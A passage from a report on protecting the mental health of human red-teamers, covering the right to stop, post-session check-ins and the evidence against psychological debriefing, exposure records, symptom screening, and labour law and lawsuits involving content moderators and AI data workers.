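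Limits and breaks can't replace the right to stop. They suit the average tester, but someone may need to leave after five minutes. They also apply to only one employer, so a tester can finish a capped session and immediately start another on a different employer's project.

### Whether testers can take back their transcripts

Deleting an attack transcript could remove the only record of a serious fault in a chatbot, whereas deleting a questionnaire usually removes just one participant's answers. The developer may also have used the transcript to train a safer model, and can't easily remove its influence from that model.

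Testers can still have good reasons to want to withdraw a transcript. A racist prompt could damage a tester's reputation if it became public with their name attached. A tester who has been stalked may draw on that experience to write convincing threats and later regret sharing it.

The company can usually meet both needs by treating the fault, the tester's words and the tester's identity separately. It can record how the attack worked and rewrite the prompt without personal details, then delete the original. It should remove the tester's name or platform ID from the transcript whenever the tester asks. The consent form should give a date after which the company can no longer withdraw the text from a published dataset or a trained model.

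Testers who withdraw a transcript should still be paid for it. On Prolific, participants can return a study after submitting it, but the button is labelled "Return and cancel reward". Cancelling the payment makes sense if the researcher keeps nothing, but a red-teaming company that keeps a rewritten version of the attack has still received the work.

Deleting all of a tester's records could also harm them. Someone who becomes ill months later may need to show how much severe material they read. The company should therefore offer to keep a count of each tester's sessions and severe replies, separate from what the tester wrote.

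### Signs of failure in the logs

If nobody ever stops early, the right to stop probably isn't working. Suppose only one session in 500 gives a tester good reason to leave. If testers felt free to go, and the sessions were independent, the chance of no early exits in all 1,920 sessions would be only about 2%. And if testers often leave in the first ten minutes but almost never in the last 30, they may be staying for the money.

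Some people stop working without leaving. Short, vague answers can be a sign of distress, and one designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* also noticed when workers ignored reminders or abandoned a task. In red-teaming, similar signs might be shorter prompts, long pauses after a severe reply, or a run of attacks too mild to succeed. Any of these could also mean boredom or a poor internet connection, so they are a reason to ask how the tester is doing, but they don't justify lowering the tester's rating.

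Feedback from people who leave early is the easiest to miss. One designer said their platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so workers who left because the content upset them never saw it. Another designer adapted a survey tool to show a feedback form whenever someone tried to leave early. This collects the missing answers, but it questions distressed people while they are trying to leave. It would be better to let the tester leave first, confirm what they will be paid, and send an optional question later.

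Finally, the company should compare how often it invites back testers who stopped early and those who didn't. Suppose ten of the 40 testers stopped early at least once, and the company invites two of them to the next project, along with 24 of the other 30. The eight who weren't invited may have been weaker testers, but they may also have lost work because they stopped. Someone outside the project team should find out why they weren't invited, and the company should invite back anyone it passed over for stopping.

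## Debriefing after a session

Testers may still be upset when a session ends, whether they finish it or leave early. Psychologists debrief research participants for this reason. A red-teaming company can copy part of the procedure, but much of it exists to correct deception. Clinicians also use the word "debriefing" for a treatment that may do harm.

### What a research debriefing contains

Universities disagree about what counts as debriefing. Centenary College gives its researchers four goals: find out what participants suspected, explain any deception considerately, make the study's real purpose clear, and leave people with a positive feeling about research. Participants should feel no worse than before the study. If someone feels worse, the researcher should refer them to counselling and fill in a form reporting the harm.

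Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023) defines debriefing more narrowly, as a way to make up for consent that was not fully informed. Researchers who mislead people must therefore explain why as early as they can. Researchers who deliberately cause a negative emotion may also need to ease it afterwards, but the university says this is "not debriefing in the sense of the IRB ethics review". A company that followed this definition literally might conclude that it did not owe its testers a debriefing because it had not deceived them.

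Princeton University's *Adult Debriefing Form* is a template that researchers fill in and give to participants. Researchers state what they told participants beforehand, what was actually true, and why they had to conceal it. They also describe each version of the experiment and the results they expect. The form then lists mental health services, further reading, the lead researcher's contact details, and an IRB contact for anyone who would rather talk to someone outside the team. If the study allows it, participants can withdraw their data and keep their payment.

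The counselling service that the form gives as an example is at Lehigh, a different university, presumably because someone adapted Lehigh's form. Researchers are supposed to replace the example, but the slip shows how easily a copied form can give people the wrong contact, such as a US crisis line for a tester in Manila.

### What changes in red-teaming

| Purpose | After a psychology study | After a red-teaming session |
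|---|---|---|
| Correct deception | Say what was false and why | Usually unnecessary |
| Explain the purpose | Reveal what the study was testing | Report what the developer did with the findings |
| Check for distress | Ask before the participant leaves | Ask repeatedly, and compare the answers with the first day's |
| Reduce distress | Help the participant recover from the material | Also help the tester leave a character behind |
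| Give contacts | Researcher, IRB and counselling | Someone outside the project, and counselling that outlasts the contract |

Testers usually know what they are trying to make the chatbot produce, so the company doesn't have to reveal it afterwards. If the company secretly watched ordinary chats for a particular fault, it should then explain what it was looking for, as a psychologist would after a study that concealed its purpose.

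Centenary's standard, that people should leave feeling no worse than when they arrived, works for a single study but can miss a slow decline over repeated sessions. Suppose a tester rates their mood at 7 out of 10 before the first session and 6 afterwards, then recovers to 6.8 before the second. If this happens every time, the tester will start the 16th session at 4, although no session has lowered their mood by more than one point. The company should compare each rating with the tester's first one as well as with the rating from an hour earlier.

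Northwestern expects the debriefer to be a member of the research team who knows the study. The equivalent in red-teaming is often the project manager, who can explain what happened to the findings. But testers may hide distress from anyone who decides which of them get more work, so someone without that role should ask about it.

### The debriefing that clinicians warn against

Psychological debriefing began as a way to maintain soldiers' morale after combat, and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. In a common version, a leader takes people through seven stages soon after a trauma. After an introduction, they describe what happened, what they thought and then how they reacted emotionally. The leader tells them that these reactions are normal, helps them plan for the future and closes the session. Some employers made debriefing compulsory, including for bank staff in Britain and Australia,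 partly hoping to prevent PTSD and the lawsuits that might follow.

Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and only nine supplied usable, comparable data. The reviewers found no evidence that debriefing individuals prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety, and concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

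The most worrying result comes from *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997), which randomly assigned 133 burn patients to a debriefing, alone or as a couple, or to no debriefing. Thirteen months later, an assessor who did not know who had been debriefed interviewed 110 of them. Sixteen of the debriefed patients (26%) had PTSD, compared with four of the others (9%).

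Debriefing may not have caused all of that difference. By chance, the debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress at the start, and both predicted a poor outcome. Rose and colleagues report that adjusting for initial distress did not change the result, but that initial distress predicted the outcome far better than debriefing did. More patients dropped out of one group than the other, which could have distorted the figures further.

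A second trial had similar results. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* is a three-year follow-up of a trial with 106 people admitted to hospital after road accidents. According to Rose and colleagues, those who were very distressed at the start did worse if they were debriefed, while debriefing made no difference to the rest. Only 61 people remained in the study by then, so this is weak evidence about the size of the harm, but it suggests that debriefing may hurt the people who most need help.

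Rose and colleagues suggest several explanations. Recounting a trauma in detail exposes people to it again, and a single session ends before their distress can subside. The session may teach people to expect symptoms they would not otherwise have had, or interfere with a healthy attempt to put the event out of their minds. People who feel ashamed may find it particularly hard to describe what happened. This difficulty could affect a tester who feels guilty about having written a convincing threat.

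Supporters of debriefing can object that most of these trials involved injured people debriefed individually, whereas the method was meant for groups such as emergency crews. Red-teamers, who meet distressing material at work, arguably resemble the crews more than the patients. Rose and colleagues accept that they cannot judge group debriefing, but they describe an unpublished trial that assigned 1,050 soldiers to group debriefing, stress education or neither, and found no differences in behaviour between the three.

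Another trial found far fewer symptoms in robbery victims debriefed within ten hours than in those debriefed after two days. All the participants were debriefed, so the result cannot show that early debriefing was better than none.

In 2018, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended in its guideline *Post-traumatic stress disorder* that clinicians not offer "psychologically-focused debriefing" to prevent or treat PTSD. NICE reviewed the guideline in April 2025 and found no new evidence that affected it. The guideline also lists remote exposure to trauma at work among the possible causes of PTSD, so its advice is relevant to employers too.

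### What a check-in can still do

This evidence does not count against a researcher who asks participants how they feel and gives them a phone number. Rose and colleagues deliberately excluded the debriefing of research participants from their review. In the treatment they studied, people relive an event, whereas a researcher checking in on a tester can find out that they are upset without asking what they read.

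Given the trials' results, the company shouldn't make testers describe the day's worst reply and how it made them feel, whether to a counsellor or a group of colleagues. It also shouldn't make any such session a condition of pay, or keep one just because testers say they like it. Rose and colleagues warn that client satisfaction is no substitute for evidence that a treatment works.

A company should also avoid overstating what the check-in can do. The company can use it to identify some of the testers who need help and tell them where to find it, but nobody has shown that check-ins prevent PTSD. An open question such as "Is there anything you'd like help with?" is better than "Are you having nightmares yet?", which might lead testers to expect nightmares.

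"End-of-session check-in" would be a safer term than "debriefing", which is easier to misunderstand. A manager who has heard that psychologists always debrief people might hire a counsellor to run the seven stages, and one who has heard that debriefing causes PTSD might cancel the check-in. In many offices, "debriefing" means a meeting about what the team found.

### What happens after crowdwork now

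Few of the 23 task designers whom Qian and colleagues interviewed for *Locating Risk* described offering workers any help afterwards. One provided a helpline and online resources as part of the study protocol. More commonly, designers inferred workers' wellbeing from the data the workers submitted.

Several designers asked for open comments and read them carefully, but others chose not to. One thought comments about a task for one product would not help with the next. Another concluded, without consulting the team, that workers would exaggerate their difficulties simply because there was a form to fill in, and stopped asking.

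A designer who stops collecting complaints, some of which may well be exaggerated, will miss the serious ones too. Another designer was surprised to learn from workers' comments that a task had left images in their heads, and that one worker believed it had given him PTSD. Designers also won't hear from people who leave before they reach the feedback form.

### Stepping out of role

Actors have a problem similar to that of a tester who spends an hour playing a white supremacist. Pendse and colleagues cite accounts of actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees, then developed similar symptoms themselves. Others had their characters' nightmares or confused the characters' thoughts with their own. These accounts show that a role can affect an actor after the performance, but not how often this happens.

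Performers use two practices to prevent this. "De-roling" reminds actors who they are apart from the character, for instance by having them treat the character as a separate person. They also debrief, which for actors means talking to each other about how it felt to play their parts.

Pendse and colleagues suggest ways to adapt de-roling for people who work alone at a computer. Testers could use a separate user profile, alias and chat application for red-teaming. Logging out would mark the end of the role, as leaving the stage does for an actor. Conflict journalists have similar rituals for viewing violent footage, such as imagining beforehand that they are putting on a raincoat.

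No one has tested any of this in red-teamers, and Pendse and colleagues argue from analogy throughout. Still, a separate profile takes almost no effort to set up and is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a company could introduce it without waiting for a trial, as long as it did not treat the profile as a reason to allow more exposure. Testers who find the raincoat silly should be free to skip it.

Debriefing should also fit the role the tester played. A tester who played a harasser may want to be reminded that the words were not their own opinions. That reminder could sound dismissive to someone who played a suicidal teenager, because they may have drawn on their own past for the role.

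### Talking within a confidentiality agreement

Colleagues may be easier to talk to than counsellors. Pendse et al. cite a survey in which content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Moderators were also less distressed where mental health services were available, but distress didn't differ significantly between those who used the services and those who didn't. These associations don't show whether counselling or conversation helps, because the most distressed people have the most reason to seek counselling, and people who are coping well may simply be more sociable.

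In other studies, some moderators said they avoided counsellors because they feared being reported to their employer, and some because they worried about traumatising the counsellor. A company can address the fear of being reported by using an outside service and explaining in writing what the service will never tell the company. To address the worry about traumatising counsellors, it can hire ones who already know this kind of work, or pay former moderators and red-teamers to support their successors, as Pendse and colleagues propose.

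Red-teamers face an extra obstacle because they usually sign confidentiality agreements that cover the weaknesses they find. Pendse and colleagues note that these agreements may not cover testers' feelings, in which case people from different companies could support each other. But a tester who is unsure what the contract allows will probably keep quiet. The company can remove the doubt with a clause such as this:

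> You may tell anyone how this work affects you and what kinds of material it involves, such as racist abuse or descriptions of torture. You may tell a doctor, therapist or lawyer anything they need to know to help you. Please do not give anyone else the details of an attack that works.

In group conversations, one tester's account of a horrible reply exposes everyone who hears it. The group can agree to discuss how the work affects them without describing what they read. NICE says that peer support groups for people with PTSD should be led by facilitators with mental health training and supervision, and run in a way that reduces the risk of worsening symptoms. A company should apply the same conditions to any group it organises for testers. Attendance should be optional, because testers who prefer not to talk about the work may be coping well.

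### Telling testers what changed

Psychologists debrief participants by explaining the purpose of the study. Red-teamers already know the purpose of their work, but they often don't know whether it achieved anything. Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators felt best about their job when they learned they had helped to save a child, but had no regular way to find out whether they had. The researchers recommend telling red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work.

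Survey evidence from moderators supports this, but nobody has run an experiment with red-teamers. The news can't arrive ten minutes after a session, because a developer may need weeks to fix a fault. A short weekly note would be more realistic. It might say that the team has reported 30 faults so far, of which the developer has fixed 18, is working on seven and has decided to leave five.

The company should include those five. Testers who later discover that the company hid them will have little reason to trust the rest of the note, and some may reasonably decide the work is no longer worth the distress. If a vendor employs the testers, its contract should require the client to supply the figures. The client may be unable to describe a fix for security reasons, but it can almost always give a count.

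### Tetris, images and text

Of all the candidates, briefly recalling a distressing image and then playing a visual computer game such as Tetris has the best experimental support, though only for reducing unwanted memories. Researchers believe that unwanted memories of a trauma are mainly visual, and that rotating and fitting the game's falling blocks competes for the mental resources that hold an image. As a result, the memory may return less often.

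Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues (2026), in *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, tested this with 99 UK health workers who had experienced trauma at work during the COVID-19 pandemic and were having at least three intrusive memories a week. In an hour-long guided online session, 40 of them listed their memories, briefly brought one to mind and played Tetris for 20 minutes, planning how to rotate the blocks. Another 39 listened to Mozart in a session of the same length, and 20 continued with whatever care they already had. The Tetris and Mozart groups could repeat their task alone whenever they liked.

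Four weeks later, the median participant in the Tetris group had 0.5 intrusive memories a week, compared with 5 in each of the other groups. The researchers found no sign of harm, and the benefit lasted six months. The trial is relevant to red-teaming because participants could still encounter trauma at work and the guides didn't need mental health qualifications.

Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma*, combined five trials with 359 people and found about seven fewer intrusive memories a week. They rated the certainty of this result as moderate. The effect on PTSD symptoms as a whole was small and less certain. Two trials they could not include in the calculation found no benefit, and one of these involved people with long-standing PTSD. The researchers call the method promising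 but not yet established, and want larger trials by independent teams.

In a laboratory study by Matura and colleagues, volunteers who did a purpose-made visual task three days after watching a trauma film had fewer intrusive memories than volunteers who did no task. A tester therefore may not have to start such a task immediately after a session.

These trials tested memories of films or real events, such as accidents and emergency caesareans, not memories of something people had read. The method could plausibly help someone who tests an image generator and keeps seeing one of its pictures. It might also help a tester who read a description of torture and now sees the scene. But if a sentence keeps coming back as words, or the tester mainly feels guilty, the theory gives no reason to expect Tetris to work.

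*A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* reports that researchers don't expect Tetris to work without the rest of the procedure, so putting the game on everyone's phone would probably achieve little. The review also reports that verbal tasks given during or soon after a trauma film have had inconsistent effects, and in some studies may have increased intrusive memories. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a word game can replace Tetris. Asking testers to write about the session straight away could be unwise for the same reason, although Pendse and colleagues suggest journaling as an alternative to talking.

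The company also shouldn't give the procedure to every tester after every session. The health workers already had intrusive memories, whereas most testers would have to search for a disturbing image to recall. Spending 20 minutes on the procedure after each of the invented project's 1,920 sessions would cost $12,800 in wages, a third of the original wage bill. If four of the 40 testers reported recurring images, giving each of them a guided hour would cost a total of $80 in wages, plus the guide's time.

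### Asking again a few days later

Asking testers at the end of a session how they feel will miss some reactions, because a tester who feels fine then may sleep badly that night.

In a project with four sessions a week, the simplest approach is to ask testers at the start of each session whether anything from the last one is still bothering them. Anyone who says yes can switch to harmless work that day for the same pay. After the final session, the company should message testers about a week later and again within a month. The second message follows NICE's advice to consider monitoring people who have some symptoms of PTSD in the month after a trauma, but not enough for a diagnosis, and to contact them again within a month.

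An end-of-session check-in for the invented project might read:

> The session is over, and you have logged out of the test account. What you wrote was part of the test, and nobody will treat it as your opinion. How do you feel now, from 0 to 10? Is there anything you would like help with? You don't have to describe what you read. You can call the counselling service at any time, and it won't tell us you called. Your answers won't affect your pay or future work.

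The last two promises are useless unless the company has made them true. Anyone who leaves early should get the same questions later, with no obligation to answer.

### Ten minutes, 48 times

A paid ten-minute debriefing after each of the 1,920 sessions adds 320 hours. At $20 an hour, that raises the wage bill of $38,400 by $6,400, or about 17%. If a staff member talks to each tester individually, the company also needs 320 hours of that person's time, or nearly 27 hours a week. The company could instead hold the debriefing within the paid hour. The wage bill would not rise, but at the same pace the testers would complete 40,000 conversations instead of 48,000.

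Besides their cost, repeated check-ins can become a formality. By the 30th session, many testers will repeat yesterday's answer so they can go home, and staff may stop listening. No study has tested a check-in repeated 48 times, but the company can see signs of this problem in its own records. A tester who has answered "7, no" in four seconds for the past ten sessions may be fine or may not have read the question.

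The company could use the full ten minutes for the first two weeks, by which time testers should know the work and most will have seen a severe reply. After that, a two-minute check at the end of each session would catch sudden reactions, and a 15-minute conversation each week would leave time to share news about fixes and discuss problems that testers can't express as a number from 0 to 10.

| Arrangement | Paid tester hours | Wages | Addition to the wage bill |
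|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes after every session | 320 | $6,400 | 16.7% |
| Two minutes after every session | 64 | $1,280 | 3.3% |
| Fifteen minutes once a week | 120 | $2,400 | 6.3% |
| Ten minutes per session for two weeks, then two minutes per session and 15 minutes a week | 207 | $4,133 | 10.8% |

The mixed arrangement takes about a third less time than a ten-minute debrief after every session. Weekly contact alone takes even less, but someone who has a bad session on Monday might wait until Friday before anyone asks about it.

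The weekly conversation shouldn't become therapy for everyone. In *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019) found some benefits from longer programmes, but the evidence was of low certainty, and they advise against giving them to everyone exposed to trauma. Whoever makes the weekly call needs to know how to listen and when to refer someone to a clinician, but should not try to provide treatment.

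Even in week 11, testers should get the full ten-minute debriefing again after events such as a new topic, an early exit, or a session that the company cut short because the tester had seen two severe replies. A tester can also ask for the longer conversation at any time, and the company should pay for it without asking why.

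## Long-term monitoring and responsibility for harm

A company's last contact with a tester is often a message sent a month after the final session. Some illness takes longer to appear, and some is caused by several projects combined. Research ethics offers little help with either because its oversight is limited to individual studies. Under the Common Rule, investigators must plan to monitor participants' safety where appropriate, and the institution must promptly tell the IRB about unexpected problems. But the IRB's oversight ends when the study closes, and it never learns what else a participant has signed up for.

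### Five consent forms, one tester

Suppose a tester takes on five tasks on three platforms. Each task has a frank consent form, and each designer limits the distressing work to one or two days a week.

| Task | Platform | Days | Hours a week | Severe replies a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting racist abuse | A | Monday, Tuesday | 4 | 1 |
| Eliciting threats | A | Thursday | 3 | 2 |
| Posing as a suicidal teenager | B | Wednesday, Friday | 4 | 2 |
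| Reviewing flagged transcripts | B | Saturday | 2 | 6 |
| Testing an image generator | C | Tuesday, Sunday | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | All seven | 16 | 14 |

The tester is now exposed every day, though no designer asked for this, and daily exposure stood out in Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators. Over 12 weeks the tester will see 168 severe replies, although no single form mentions more than 72. Platforms A and B could each add up their own two tasks and find three days of work a week, but no platform can see all seven days.

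If a tester working for five companies develops PTSD in the tenth week, each company can argue that work for the other four caused it. If a company had promised to pay for counselling if "this project" causes harm, the tester would have to prove which project caused the harm.

### A record that the tester keeps

The nuclear industry has the same problem with contractors who move between sites. In the European Union, these workers have a personal record of their radiation doses. In the United States, a nuclear operator must find out what dose certain workers have already received that year, so that the total stays below the legal limit.

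A red-teaming record could list the date, hours, topic, medium and role of each session, and how many replies an automated grader flagged as severe. It should leave out the prompts and replies. Most companies already log this information, so producing the record would cost very little.

The comparison with radiation is imperfect because regulators base dose limits on decades of evidence linking radiation to cancer, whereas nobody knows how many descriptions of torture make someone ill. Companies may also disagree about which replies count as severe. The record should therefore emphasise hours and days, which mean the same everywhere, with the number of severe replies as a rough guide. Any first limit should probably be on days per week.

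The tester should hold the record, because companies could use a shared register as a blacklist. A company that wants to hire a tester only needs to know whether the new task would take them over the limit. A tester who is short of money could still leave tasks out of the record, but would have less reason to if the company offered harmless work at the same pay.

### Screening 40 testers

Exposure records can't show how a particular person is coping, so a company could ask testers to complete a short monthly symptom questionnaire, such as the PTSD checklist that trauma film researchers use.

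Suppose four of the invented project's 40 testers (10%) have a disorder. The questionnaire flags 80% of people who have one (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity).

| | Has a disorder | Has no disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Cleared | 0.8 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The questionnaire flags about seven testers, three of them ill and four healthy, and misses one who is ill. A flagged tester has a 47% chance of having a disorder. If only 2% of testers were ill, which is possible in a project of four hours a week, that chance would fall to 14%. The company should therefore offer flagged testers a talk with a clinician, and shouldn't take them off the project because of a score.

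More frequent screening would produce more false alarms. If the errors were independent, three monthly questionnaires would flag about ten of the 36 healthy testers at least once, and 12 weekly ones would flag about 26. In practice, the same people tend to score high each time, so the real numbers would be lower.

Fear can distort the results more than a poor questionnaire does. If fear leads half of the ill testers to hide their symptoms, the questionnaire will detect an average of 1.6 of the four instead of 3.2, and even a perfect questionnaire would detect only two.

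A flagged tester may have been ill before the project began or become ill because of another job. The cause doesn't affect whether they need help, but it matters to a board deciding whether the project is harmful. Where the law allows health questions, testers should therefore complete the questionnaire once before they see any distressing material.

### When to pause, and what to report

Large clinical trials often have an independent committee that examines the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early. The researchers usually agree on the criteria for stopping beforehand, so nobody can relax them once the trial starts. A red-teaming project could have similar stopping rules for each tester and for the project as a whole.

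A rule for individuals might be to move testers to harmless work, on the same pay, if they report recurring images or bad sleep for two weeks in a row. Testers should be able to appeal to the outside clinician, since some will be upset for reasons unrelated to the work and may prefer to continue.

The rule for pausing the project has to allow for false alarms. If all 40 testers were healthy, the questionnaire would flag four on average, and a board that paused whenever five or more were flagged would stop a harmless project 37% of the time. Raising the threshold to eight cuts this to about 4%, but in the example above, with four testers ill, the questionnaire flags only about seven. The board would do better to count cases that a clinician has confirmed and that weren't present at the start. Two might be enough for a pause. Some people become depressed in any 12-week period, so the board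 would use the pause to investigate and could then let the project resume.

The clinician should give the board only the number of cases. Even that number could identify someone on a very small team, so a company with four testers on a topic should count their cases together with those of other testers.

Incident reports cover events that questionnaires miss. Testers and managers should report a model reply worse than anything in the pilot, illegal material, a tester who leaves in distress, or a manager who discourages a tester from stopping. The reports should go to the board as well as the project manager, and testers should be able to file them anonymously.

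Official injury records are unlikely to fill this gap in the United States. Under federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules, an employer doesn't treat a mental illness as work-related unless the worker voluntarily provides a qualified professional's opinion that it is. This protects privacy, but it also means that a company's injury log can be empty even when several testers are ill.

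### Why testers may not want monitoring

Many data workers already feel watched. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Outlier, a platform where freelancers produce training data for the AI company Scale AI. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the complaints, which allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work. Some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research group found that someone could turn the recorded data into a video of the whole session.

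*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not yet established any wrongdoing. Whatever they decide, contributors who need the next task can't refuse tracking any more easily than they can refuse a distressing topic, so their agreement is weak evidence that they accept being tracked.

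Health information can seem even riskier to share. Reuters' *Meta used AI to target workers with medical conditions for layoffs* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Meta used AI to score and rank employees for dismissal, and that workers with medical conditions suffered as a result. A tester who has read about these allegations may well deny having nightmares when asked.

Workers may also fear retaliation if they complain. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports on 2,062 people in Barcelona laid off by a contractor that moderated content for Meta. More than half had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and a small union says the layoffs were retaliation. The contractor blamed the end of its contract with Meta, and the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

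An outside health service should keep all of the testers' answers about their symptoms, and the company should receive only totals. The answers should never enter the system that assigns work. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban would cover an app that detected a tester's low mood and sent them fewer tasks, even if its designers meant well.

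### Two legal ideas about consent

Researchers must get consent before exposing someone to risk, even if they have already reduced that risk, unless the IRB waives the requirement. Under workplace safety law, employers must reduce hazards whether or not workers accept them, so a signed form doesn't excuse a factory that leaves the guard off a saw.

A red-teaming company should get workers' consent and also comply with safety law, since each covers a weakness in the other. Consent can fail to protect a worker who needs the money. Safety law gives workers little say over the risks that remain once the employer has complied, and a worker may have good personal reasons to avoid a topic that most people tolerate.

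US federal workplace safety law protects employees but not independent contractors. It requires employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm", a standard that fits physical injuries from falls much better than PTSD. OSHA also recognises a narrow right to refuse dangerous work, but a tester whose sleep is slowly getting worse is unlikely to qualify. The employee must reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and lack the time to get the danger corrected through an inspection. Where possible, they must also have first asked the employer to fix it.

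California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. Steve McKinney's December 2024 lawsuit over the pay and status of Scale AI's contributors involved this test, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. Scale denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement covering contributors who lived in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Federal safety law uses a different test, so the case doesn't show that OSHA would protect these contributors.

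European safety law is broader. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work, starting by avoiding risks and dealing with them at source. Workers' own duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. Workers may have regular health checks if they wish, and can leave without penalty if they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. But it too mainly protects people with an employer.

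The Platform Work Directive, which EU governments adopted in October 2024, could cover more red-teamers. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) describes the directive's central rule, under which a platform that directs and controls someone's work must prove that the person is self-employed. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers gain the right to have a person review significant automated decisions. A tester who loses access to work after reporting symptoms could use that right to find out why.

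*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. A day earlier, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three countries with the necessary laws, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. About half of the countries without laws on 1 December were debating them. Testers in a country without such a law generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until that country passes one.

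The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, has gone further on paper. On 12 June 2026, its members adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation, and some of its protections, including a safe and healthy working environment, apply whatever the worker's status. The Convention also requires countries to take appropriate measures to prevent occupational diseases and other injuries to platform workers' health.

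Paid red-teaming through a platform seems to fit this description, but the Convention binds only countries that ratify it. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, voted against it, and the UK abstained. Negotiators also ran out of time to finish the companion recommendation, which would have given governments more detailed guidance.

### What the lawsuits show about consent

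Consent matters more in a contractor's lawsuit than in an employee's claim. An injured US employee usually claims workers' compensation, which does not depend on fault, although states differ on whether it covers purely psychological injuries. A contractor generally has to sue for negligence, and the company can argue that the worker knew the danger and accepted it. No court has clearly decided whether that argument works for people who review or create distressing material for technology companies.

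The best-known case was settled before a court could decide it. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook content through a staffing firm, sued in September 2018, saying the work had given her PTSD. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. Each moderator was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to improve access to counselling and to provide tools that muted sound and removed colour. A California court gave final approval in 2021. The settlement suggests that Facebook didn't want to rely on the argument that the moderators had chosen the job, but companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid bad publicity.

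In Kenya, the argument has mostly been about who employed the moderators. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, summarised the cases in March 2026. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. In March 2023, after Meta closed the moderation hub that Sama ran, 183 moderators sued over unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them.

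Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. A judge ruled that it was their "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court ordered Facebook to provide the moderators with medical and psychiatric care. Mediation failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could continue, and neither had gone to trial by March 2026.

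Former Meta content moderators are seeking $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya (TechCabal, *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*). A separate group of 30 is seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, was still calling for compensation in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

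So far, the Kenyan judges have focused more on who controlled the work than on what the moderators signed. The order to provide care also matters because it came before anyone had decided who was at fault. But no judge has yet ruled on whether the moderators accepted the injury by taking the job.

The closest case to red-teaming is a lawsuit against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. Morgante (2025) reports in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* that contract workers who trained AI models filed it in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025. The workers say they developed PTSD, depression and anxiety. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *Tasked with Troubling Content* that some of them allegedly had to hold hours-long conversations with an AI about subjects such as suicide and child sexual assault. The workers also claim moral injury, and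 "institutional betrayal" by companies that failed to protect them.

The case was still pending when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits since. The workers say they did not receive sufficient warning, so the quality of their consent is in dispute. A detailed consent form would help a company defend itself against that claim, but not against their other complaint, that the companies provided too little support and too few safeguards. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to offer medical monitoring, treatment and a procedure for investigating complaints as well as an opt-out from disturbing content, so it evidently does not expect the opt-out to be enough.

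An arbitration agreement may matter more than a consent form when a worker brings a claim for harm. Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms* reports that a federal judge sent one TikTok moderator's claim against the contractor that had hired her to private arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that another moderator, Reece Young, settled with TikTok in August 2025 on undisclosed terms. Other workers can't learn from either outcome whether agreeing to see the material weakened the claim. A company that wants testers to trust its consent form should not put an arbitration clause in the same contract.

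### What workers' organisations ask for

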